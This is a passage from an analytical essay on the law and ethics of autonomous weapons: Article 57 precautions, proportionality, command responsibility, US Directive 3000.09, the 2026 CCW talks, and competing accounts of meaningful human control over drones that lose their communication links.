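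More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not. Schmitt and Thurnher were military lawyers at the US Naval War College. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), they note that most of the rules in the relevant part of the Protocol nevertheless reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

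States outside the treaty can still dispute the details. In September 2026, Türkiye told a group of government experts on autonomous weapons that it accepted the word "must" in several paragraphs only as far as its existing obligations went. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, it also said its acceptance did not show that those paragraphs were settled customary law.

### Does someone have to be able to cancel until impact?

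Suppose a crew sends a drone without a communication link to attack an ammunition depot, and ten minutes later a school bus breaks down at the gate. Article 57 would require an operator who saw the bus to call off the attack, but nobody sees it because the drone has no link.

On a narrow reading, nobody breaches the duty to cancel an attack when a vehicle can't be recalled, because the duty applies only if the problem "becomes apparent". Nobody can recall an artillery shell or most torpedoes either, and states that have ratified the Protocol still use them. If the law required a person to be able to cancel every attack until impact, these weapons would be unlawful, but governments do not treat them as unlawful.

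Other parts of Article 57 make it harder for an attacker to avoid the duty by not looking. They require "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and feasible precautions in the choice of weapon. If the crew had a fibre-optic drone that could reach the depot and a pilot free to fly it, they would need a good reason to send a drone that nobody could stop.

The narrow reading seems right about the duty to cancel alone, but that doesn't make every launch without a link lawful. The attacker still has to justify giving up the ability to cancel, which gets harder the longer the weapon is out of contact. A shell lands within a minute or two, whereas a loitering munition might search for hours. Justification is also harder if the attacker could have programmed the weapon to hold fire after losing its link without giving up much military advantage.

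Software could cancel some attacks, for example by making the drone break off if it detects people near the depot. Under the Protocol, humans would still have the duty to cancel, and they would need grounds for believing that the software can detect, for example, a bus full of children in the rain.

### One attack or many?

An "attack" in the legal sense can include several engagements. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but this definition does not show where one attack ends and the next begins. When a weapon is sent against a set of targets, treating the engagements as one attack or several can change the proportionality judgement.

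A commander might release drones against ten military trucks, nine in empty fields and one beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill eight civilians. If the release counts as one attack, the commander weighs eight deaths against ten trucks. If each strike counts as a separate attack, nine raise no problem, but the commander must weigh eight deaths against one truck for the tenth. The commander might accept the combined attack but refuse the tenth strike on its own.

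There is some support for treating the release as one attack. The commander makes a single decision, and an artillery barrage against one enemy position is normally a single attack even though it involves many shells. Britain and several other states declared on ratification that they would assess military advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it.

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as if they were one. Grouping targets this way hides the people who live between them, and it does so for drone strikes too. When drones find their target trucks over an hour and across several villages, their strikes look more like many attacks than one barrage.

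Even if the release is a single attack, the commander cannot ignore the clinic. Feasible precautions would include removing the tenth truck from the set or drawing the permitted area to exclude it. If the drones cannot follow such a restriction, the commander may have to give up the other nine trucks or attack them another way.

The "many attacks" view also has a problem, because no person judges the later strikes when they happen. Either the software has to judge proportionality, which would mean weighing military advantage against lives, or the commander has to set limits beforehand that make every possible strike acceptable. The commander can do that for warships on an empty sea, but in a town the limits might be so tight that the drones could hardly attack anything.

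### How long does a proportionality judgement stay valid?

The Protocol sets no expiry time for an approval. A commander who approves a strike in advance has to predict who will be there at impact. If the commander sees an empty yard and approves a strike for three hours later, they have to consider who might arrive in that time.

A simple model shows how quickly such a forecast can weaken. If people arrive at random and then stay, the chance that an empty place is still empty after a time t is

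P = e^(−t/T)

where T is the average wait for the first arrival. Suppose a family turns up at the yard every two hours on average. The yard has a 92 percent chance of still being empty after ten minutes, 61 percent after an hour and 22 percent after three hours. A commander who wanted at least a 90 percent chance would have to set the approval to expire after about 13 minutes. For a remote bunker where somebody turns up once a month, the same standard would allow about three days.

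People do not arrive at random. An air-raid warning may fill a cellar in two minutes, and a market opens on the same morning every week. Requiring an empty yard is also stricter than the law's proportionality rule, which permits some expected civilian harm if the target is important enough. Still, judging by the model, a single expiry time for every target would be a poor rule. The hours assigned to each cell of Carey's proposed map would have to depend on how fast that place fills with people.

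The reported failure in the strike on the school in Minab concerned the duty to verify the target, so an expiry time on the approval would not have saved the school.

### Can an unsupervised weapon be lawful?

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that autonomous weapons can be used lawfully. Their argument depends on distinguishing a weapon that is unlawful in itself from an unlawful use of a lawful weapon. For example, a rifle is lawful, but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. They accept that customary law already prohibits some conceivable autonomous weapons, such as ones that nobody could direct at a military target, and that the law would severely limit the use of others. For the rest, an attack would be unlawful only if someone used the weapon in a way that broke the ordinary rules.

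Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that such a weapon always involves human decisions, because someone programs its limits and someone decides to use it in a particular place. But they expected military pressure to remove people from the later decisions, because operators are expensive, enemies can jam their links, and future combat may be too fast for them. They cite an estimate that a single Predator drone needed 55 or more crew and support staff. They thought a ban might lead to more civilian deaths if it ruled out weapons that would have done less harm than the alternatives.

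The 2013 claim that a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board" is out of date. Russia has since fielded drones that reportedly choose targets without a communication link. The general legal argument doesn't depend on that claim, and it seems sound for a weapon whose targets and surroundings its user can predict. It helps much less with a drone over a village, because a commander cannot check whether the conditions that would make the attack lawful are met.

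Commenting on a draft of the experts' report, the ICRC (2026) supported a ban on using autonomous weapons when the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. In its view, this ban follows from the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The two sides therefore agree that existing law applies and forbids some autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether that law is enough.

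According to its summary of the same paper, the ICRC (2026) also recommends going beyond present law by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military "by nature". That category includes tanks but not a warehouse that a drone crew has borrowed, which is military only by its use. Under these rules, a drone without a communication link could still be used to hunt for rocket launchers, if its user could limit the effects, but not to kill whatever soldiers it found in a field. The ban would rule out some lawful attacks, because soldiers are normally lawful targets, but it would avoid relying on a machine to judge whether a soldier is surrendering.

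### Who is responsible when a strike goes wrong?

Suppose a drone without a link destroys a bus that its software misclassified as a military truck. Investigators could look at the operator who launched it, the commander who approved the target set, the officer who chose the lost-link default and the officials who approved the design. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew. The state is still responsible under the Protocol for what its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation, but that is separate from any individual's criminal guilt.

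War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who sends a drone down a road knowing that it cannot tell buses from trucks may be guilty, but one who relied in good faith on test results that proved wrong probably isn't.

Command responsibility adds a duty to control subordinates. Under the Protocol, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and failed to take all feasible steps to prevent or punish it. The founding statute of the International Criminal Court goes further for military commanders, also covering those who should have known.

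Command responsibility fits a crew that keeps firing at ambulances better than a drone that makes a mistake, because a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. If the operator who launched it also did nothing wrong, the commander may have no subordinate's breach to answer for. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own order was criminal.

The commander's knowledge can change, though. Suppose testers report that one strike in 100 will hit a civilian vehicle, and four of the first 20 do. If the testers' figure were correct and the strikes independent, the chance of four or more such hits would be roughly 1 in 24,000. A commander who sees that record can no longer rely on the test results when ordering the next launch.

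If a weapon without a communication link sends back no video and nobody visits the site, the commander may not learn that earlier strikes hit civilians. Follow-up reconnaissance and stored flight data can therefore be used to establish who is responsible as well as to improve the software. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation told the expert group that human control is needed to settle who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon breaks the law. Human control helps settle that if it leaves evidence of what each person knew, but a signature on an approval form provides little such evidence.

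### The American review under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a human in the loop, and the appropriate level may vary with the weapon, the target and the place. The Pentagon applies this standard mainly by reviewing weapons, not individual strikes.

Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice, unless an exemption applies. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials consider whether the design allows for human judgement, whether it reduces the chance and consequences of failure, and whether there are adequate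 plans for testing. At the second review, they also check training, operating procedures and the controls for human operators. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are certain supervised weapons that defend ships, bases and vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review. A drone that hits only trucks an operator has locked onto would normally not need senior approval, but one that searches a road for trucks to hit would.

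The review can stop a badly designed weapon, but it cannot determine whether a commander should use an approved one over a particular village at a particular time. That depends on the rules of engagement and on the commander, who may have much less time and information than the reviewers had.

By late September, the Pentagon had not released the directive update due early that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post report. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The following year's act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons, but neither provision requires a person to approve each attack.

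The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April suggests that policy is moving toward greater autonomy. It says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but this describes present practice, not the future warfare that the doctrine's chapter discusses.

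In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They plan to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

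Vincent describes no change to the standard of human judgement or to the review. The command would be part of the Pentagon, so the directive would presumably apply to it. If the command succeeds, reviewers will probably have more weapons to assess each year and face the same pressure as a supervisor with a growing queue.

### Britain and Ukraine

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out a policy in 2022 that calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Britain could therefore stop having a person choose every target and still follow the policy. A commander who limits a drone to attacking rocket launchers in one valley for one hour would arguably comply. Much looser limits would arguably comply too, unless someone specifies which contexts require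 a person to look at the target.

Britain has taken a position close to the middle in the treaty talks. According to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it welcomed the experts' report in September and asked for a new mandate with broad support, based on the existing law of war. It did not call for a binding treaty in that statement.

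Ukraine's official position is that people decide. This is hard to reconcile with its defence ministry's description of middle-strike drones, unless approving a square of the map counts as the human decision. Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want freedom to use autonomous weapons, because it needs drones that work under jamming. Martyshchenko, citing The Guardian, reports that Ukraine was nevertheless among the states that supported or would have accepted a new protocol on these weapons.

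### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report at the end of a session scheduled to close on 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

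The agreed elements describe autonomous weapons by their capabilities, not their designers' intentions. A weapon can fall outside the description if it attacks a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said this means a group that those "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If people approve only a class of target in advance and the machine picks the objects within it, the weapon still fits the description.

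This is close to the American distinction between a particular flotilla and a type of tank. It treats a drone sent after five trucks that scouts have been following differently from a drone sent after any truck of that model. A commander could not avoid the description by calling a whole class of vehicles a "group".

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the elements affirm that "human control and judgment are required for compliance with international law". The chair's summary adds that they specify how people exercise this control, and that people must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The summary does not list particular limits on time or area. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' working draft from the previous December, had called for "context-appropriate"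 human judgement and control, and included limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The group rewrote much of that draft before agreeing.

In the last days, the group also removed text including references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch, which blames Russia and the United States in particular. The ICRC had treated the predictability and reliability requirements as part of what makes the ban on uncontrollable effects effective. Without such requirements, a commander can hardly anticipate a weapon's effects.

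IANS reports that a further requirement was deleted from an earlier text: people would have had to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. This requirement would have mattered most for weak links. Taken literally, it demanded something close to consent for every target that AI finds, so a drone cut off from its operator would have had to hold fire. That is probably why states building drones to work under jamming objected.

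The remaining text allows very different practices. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understands one paragraph to allow autonomous functions within mission limits that a person authorised earlier. Under that reading, nearly every arrangement for weak communication links could comply, including approving a broad class of targets over a wide area.

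### The November review conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, led in public by Brazil, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to a second Anews report.

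Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the changes in wording. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account of the motives is partisan, but the sequence is informative:

| Stage | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
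| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. It is, but the same states can block it again in 2028.

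Reports of how many countries want binding rules vary because they count different things. By September, 76 states had backed moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, about 55 percent of all parties. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, puts support in November at around 100 countries, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The ICRC cites 163 states that supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument, though voting for it does not commit a state to a particular ban.

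### The case for and against a binding treaty

Supporters want rules before armed forces depend on these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns of unlawful killings and weaker accountability, and says that more reports of such weapons being tested and used are emerging. Austria argued at the September preparatory meeting that without a common standard, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

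Russia replied at the same meeting that the law of war already applies in full, that human control helps ensure compliance, and that each state should choose its own form of control. It sees no convincing case for new prohibitions and claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. The United States also holds that existing law is sufficient. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains these positions differently, saying that leading developers want fewer restrictions.

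It is unsettled how existing law applies to these weapons, which weakens the claim that the law is sufficient. Two commanders could both read Article 57 and disagree about whether a drone without a communication link must hold fire by default, or whether ten strikes count as one attack. A treaty could settle such questions, but not if it merely repeated the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

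Enforcement would be difficult even with clear rules. A drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting, which a crew could change before take-off, so inspecting drones would be harder than counting missiles. Investigators might learn afterwards which setting was used from flight records or wreckage, as Ukrainian officials tried to do in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require states to keep flight records.

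Løvold thinks serious supporters will now have to work outside the CCW, where a majority could write a treaty without Russian or American consent. Other states wrote treaties this way on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty.

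## When human approval stops being meaningful

The treaty phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" comes from an earlier one, "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the earlier phrase in 2013, when he urged the British government to require such control over individual attacks. It means that a person must actually control the use of force, but Moyes and his organisation said little at first about what that requires. According to Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, some governments probably found the term too political, but the new wording has not ended the argument about what it means.

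The main writers on the subject agree that it isn't enough to put a person somewhere in the process, but they disagree about what else is needed. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* calls it "excessively loose" to require only that an operator be in the chain of decisions leading to a strike. Operators often have too little information and time, and they tend to accept whatever the system presents.

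### Tracking and tracing

Several later accounts start from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapt a theory from the philosophy of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help an injured stranger, but the phobia prevents them from acting on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to people and machines acting together, and set two necessary conditions:

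- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and likely effects, and can also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

A system tracks a fact only if its answer would change when the fact did, so one correct answer isn't enough. A system that checks a target for children has to report them if and only if they are there. The paper's example is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Drone software could make a similar mistake if all the military trucks in its training pictures were muddy. It might do well in tests and then attack a farmer in a muddy truck.

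No recognition software is perfect, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept a reasonable threshold of reliability, which they don't specify. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) treats tracking as a matter of degree, which seems sensible.

The tracing condition works like responsibility for drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. The condition fails when different people each have half of the required understanding. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This could easily happen with a lost-link default. An engineer might know the drone keeps attacking after an outage, while the commander who sends it believes it returns.

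Neither condition requires an operator to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Peter Asaro's view that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack, and Mark Roorda's view that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. They agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but doubt that commanders understand these weapons well enough for procedures to suffice. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) similarly requires operators to know that a system is reliable and suits the context. That standard is hard to meet when makers publish no error rates.

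An attack can be under meaningful human control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants. If Russian crews meant to blow up petrol stations, the drone in Zaporizhzhia may have been under meaningful human control in this sense.

### People make every moral decision

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes a simpler rule. Under it, people make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people made earlier.

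Their examples show that the rule is hard to apply. A guided torpedo carries out a decision people made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound has a less precise order. An unmanned vessel told to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat has more freedom still. Van Diggelen and colleagues say there is no clear boundary along this spectrum, and that experts have to judge whether the machine is interpreting its orders. But they also rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken strictly, that would exclude a drone that picks one of two military trucks, because its choice determines which driver dies.

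Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from realtime control, which they exercise as it arises. With prior control, people have time to think but less accurate information about the situation. Realtime control gives them current information if the link can carry it, but may leave no time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues would usually combine the two, making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and using realtime control for last-minute changes. Without a link, only prior control is possible. They would then restrict where the machine may operate, for example by allowing armed ground robots on open battlefields but not in towns. They say some weapons may not be acceptable anywhere.

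Operators also need enough time and information to make the decisions assigned to them. Otherwise they may be blamed for a badly designed system that they never controlled, a situation researchers call a "moral crumple zone".

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose measuring whether people feel in control separately from whether they have the expertise, time and awareness to decide. In an early trial, eight soldiers worked with unarmed, dog-shaped robots in a virtual-reality search and rescue mission. Some said control mattered but they did not want to have to approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The trial was small and recorded impressions, so it cannot show how well people control an armed robot. But over a weak link, it would be hard to limit approval requests and also keep people aware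 of what the robot is doing.

### From control to command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace "control" with "command". In Australian military doctrine, command covers responsibility, authority and decision-making, while control is a narrower authority concerned with carrying out orders. Many Western armies also practise mission command, which began in the Prussian army. A commander states a mission's purpose and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose. Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine act autonomously within a commander's intent in much the same way.

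Weak links are one of the main reasons Hepworth and colleagues prefer delegated authority to direct human control. An enemy can disrupt a system that needs a continuous, high-bandwidth connection, but a machine with delegated authority can carry on. They also argue that direct human control loses the speed that makes armies want autonomy. Devitt had already used the phrase "meaningful human command" for her advance directives, which set out what a machine may do in particular scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues rely more on the commander's general intent.

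A 2026 monograph from the US Army War College Press makes the related recommendation that the Pentagon define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process and stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

The comparison with mission command is seriously weakened by the fact that a human subordinate understands more than the order contains. A lieutenant ordered to stop traffic on a road knows without being told that the commander doesn't want an ambulance destroyed. Drawing on earlier work, Hepworth and colleagues list how far each of six principles of mission command applies to machines. Mutual trust doesn't apply. Shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative apply only in part. Only risk acceptance applies fully, and that offers little reassurance if other people bear the risk.

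Part of the disagreement is about how to define meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, so a drone without a communication link cannot be under such control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the ability to intervene, and under their definition a well-informed command could count as control. The substantive question is how much of an order a machine may interpret.

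Hepworth and colleagues also argue that fears of an accountability gap are misplaced because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. Someone does always launch the weapon, but the tracing condition requires more, since that person may have no idea what it will do.

### The argument that approval becomes a formality

The case against relying on approval over a weak link can be put in three steps:

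1. An approval is a judgement on an attack only if the approver can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.
2. With a thin link and a short time to answer, the approver often can't.
3. In those cases, therefore, the approval is a formality.

The first premise is too strong if "can tell" means being certain, because even soldiers looking straight at a target are often uncertain. A better version applies the tracking condition to a person, so that the approver must be much less likely to approve an unlawful target than a lawful one.

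Suppose that 10 of 100 requests concern unlawful targets. The figures below are invented:

| Approver | Lawful targets approved | Unlawful targets approved | Share of approved attacks that are unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 10% |
| Refuses half at random | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 10% |
| Has a poor picture and usually says yes | 81 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 9% |
| Has a good picture | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 2.4% |
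| Has a poor picture and refuses when in doubt | 27 of 90 | 0.2 of 10, on average | 0.7% |

A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that someone is exercising judgement. The approver in the second row refuses half the requests, yet the proportion of attacks that are unlawful stays the same.

The premise also needs to allow for what the approver already knows. Suppose scouts have watched a rocket launcher in a closed quarry all morning and seen no civilians. The operator may only need to confirm that the launcher is still there, which a small picture can show. Several people can share a judgement like this as long as someone is responsible for each part. Nobody may have checked for civilians if the operator assumes that the scouts did and the scouts assume that the operator will.

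The second premise is an empirical claim, and it holds more often for some targets than for others. A small still image may be enough to recognise a truck but will rarely show whether a man is trying to surrender. An army could also give some approvers more time by assigning each of them fewer drones. It is plausible that approvers often lack the evidence they need for strikes on people and in towns, but nobody has published a count of how often this happens.

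The conclusion applies to approvals from a person who can't tell whether the target is lawful, but it doesn't mean the approval requirement is useless. The approver in the last row also has a poor picture, but refuses when in doubt and so makes a real decision. As a result, 63 of the 90 lawful attacks don't happen. If a commander punishes missed targets, that approver will probably start to act like the one in the first row. Even when someone approves everything, the requirement still prevents attacks while the link is down.

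Using the argument to defend advance approval raises another difficulty. A commander who authorises attacks on a type of truck will not see the particular trucks, so if a person must be able to judge each target, advance approval fails too. The argument then supports holding fire or banning such weapons as much as it supports deciding earlier.

### Deliberate limits instead of a hurried click

In his Lieber Institute essay, Carey argues that responsibility should attach to decisions that commanders really make, at human speed and with adequate information. Choosing where, when and against what a drone may attack can be such a decision. He says that approving a machine's suggestion in seconds often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

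He also cites a proposal from David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Omand would have commanders assign weights to the considerations in the law of war, which the machine would then apply and record. A commander would have to state in advance how much the risk to civilians counts against the value of a target. Investigators could examine that choice later, whereas an operator's click doesn't record any reasons. But the weights can be badly chosen, and no set of weights helps if the machine fails to detect the civilians.

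The earlier example of tanks among civilian vehicles gives Carey some support. Choosing the quieter area cut the average number of wrong attacks from two to 0.2. An approver would have to catch 90 percent of the errors to do as well, and one who caught 30 percent would only reduce the average to 1.4.

The same figures support using both methods rather than choosing between them. In the quieter area, an approver who caught 30 percent of the errors would cut the wrong attacks further, to 0.14. If the commander had misjudged the area and it contained 200 civilian vehicles, the approver would again reduce two wrong attacks to 1.4. Because a weak check can still prevent some wrong attacks, Carey goes too far when he calls a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions "worse than none at all". That would be true only if the click led commanders to take less care over the limits or allowed them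 to blame the operator.

Carey has better support for his claim that officials rely on the phrase "human in the loop" without accepting what it requires. He cites a British armed forces minister who said there must be a human in the loop but that it must also be possible to take the human out when required.

### Wood's case for control without supervision

Wood argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon they can no longer reach. He thinks requiring control over each individual attack is "a ban in disguise", because it would rule out even defensive systems that shoot down missiles. Some campaigners would accept that description. Wood quotes Human Rights Watch as writing in 2016 that people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", and that only a ban could guarantee this.

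Wood's own account depends on the limits that people set beforehand. Suppose an anti-tank drone can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites, send it at night when nobody is working, or require several kinds of sensor to agree before it attacks. Each restriction rules out some possible mistakes. If the users understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, Wood calls it a "will-extending" system, meaning one that carries out what they want.

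Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading", in which people let a machine decide for them. His main example is software that recommends targets to a human. If the human simply defers to it, he thinks the human no longer controls anything, even though nothing happens without their approval. An autonomous weapon with carefully chosen limits could therefore be under better human control than a remotely operated one whose operator approves whatever appears.

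That is a good reply to anyone who judges control by counting an operator's clicks. Wood is less convincing when he argues that control requires very little. He criticises the tracking condition with the example of an office thermostat, which he controls even though it cannot detect that a sick colleague is coming and needs a warmer room. He also says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is using it negligently. On this view, almost any weapon that works as its user expects is under meaningful control, so the term no longer separates careful uses from reckless ones, and people would still disagree about whether a use was careful.

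One of Wood's military examples has a related problem. A soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square, and Wood says that each vehicle the weapon attacks is a result of the soldier's will. But the soldier probably wouldn't want to destroy a vehicle whose crew had climbed out with a white flag. If it attacked that vehicle, the weapon would be following the instruction while doing something the soldier didn't want, which is what the tracking condition is meant to catch.

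Wood's conclusion assumes that users act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission. He says that greater distance in time or space will probably require more precautions. He also says that he isn't necessarily arguing for autonomous weapons, only that lack of control is not a sufficient objection to them.

### What Ramos learned from a mistaken order

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement but opens with a case where his own failed. In August 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility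 were his.

Ramos objects to letting the machine make the lethal decision. The story doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes than machines, and he doesn't claim that it does. He says that AI which combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He also limits his objection to close combat on the ground, and grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace.

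Ramos's main reason is that soldiers interpret what they see, while computers compare it with statistical patterns. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers try to work out which from the child's behaviour and the setting. Ramos thinks that more data and computing power won't give a machine this ability. That claim is much stronger than saying present software is unreliable, and it is harder to establish because nobody knows what future systems will be able to do.

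In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula draws the opposite lesson from military operations. He expects well-designed autonomous weapons, with suitable control measures and experienced operators, to make the use of force more ethical. The two views may differ less on missiles used over the sea than on robots used in streets.

Ramos's reason for keeping a human also counts against some approvals given over a weak link. A soldier on the street may be able to watch the child for a minute, call out or move closer. An operator with one small still image can do none of this. If human judgement matters because people can interpret behaviour, the person approving the target needs to be able to see that behaviour. In the kind of fight Ramos describes, a drone should presumably hold fire when its link can't show this.

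### The view that machines should never select people

Some critics would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than any soldier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise these critics' position as the principle that it is wrong to let a machine control a human being's life and death, however advanced the machine is. The Holy See is one of these critics. The best form of the argument is about the person who dies. Killing someone is so serious that another person ought to consider whether to do it, and matching sensor data to a target profile involves no such consideration.

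Heller (2023) responds that critics compare machines with an idealised human who perceives accurately and thinks rationally, whereas real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful. Ramos's account of his own error is closer to this description than to the ideal. Heller also objects that these critics treat a weapon as though it decided to kill the way a person does.

*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, accepts that machines need not decide as people do. It objects that a machine would take over a role that previously depended on human judgement, and that this change matters morally in itself. *Crimes of Dispassion* also raises a concern about scale, because systematic methods of killing have been part of some of the most destructive episodes of modern history, including genocide.

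Artillery poses a difficulty for the principle, because a gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it either. Defenders of the principle can answer that the gunner chooses a place and the shell doesn't select which people there to kill. But then they are objecting to the machine's selection itself, even when it spares people a shell would have killed.

A drone that selects only objects may also select people indirectly, since a tank, for example, has a crew. The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly would not rule out autonomous attacks on tanks. One can defend this distinction on practical grounds, because a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant and its crew can sometimes abandon it. The distinction is harder to defend against the objection that nobody considered the individuals who died.

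A hurried approval also fails to satisfy the principle that somebody must consider whether a particular person should die. If the operator can't see what that person is doing, clicking to approve the target satisfies the principle no better than a software match does.

### Six cases

The table below applies these authors' accounts to cases that none of them judged exactly. "Limits beforehand" is Wood's account, and the last column applies the view that machines should never select people.

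| Case | Tracking and tracing | People make every moral decision | Human command | Limits beforehand | Machines never select people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
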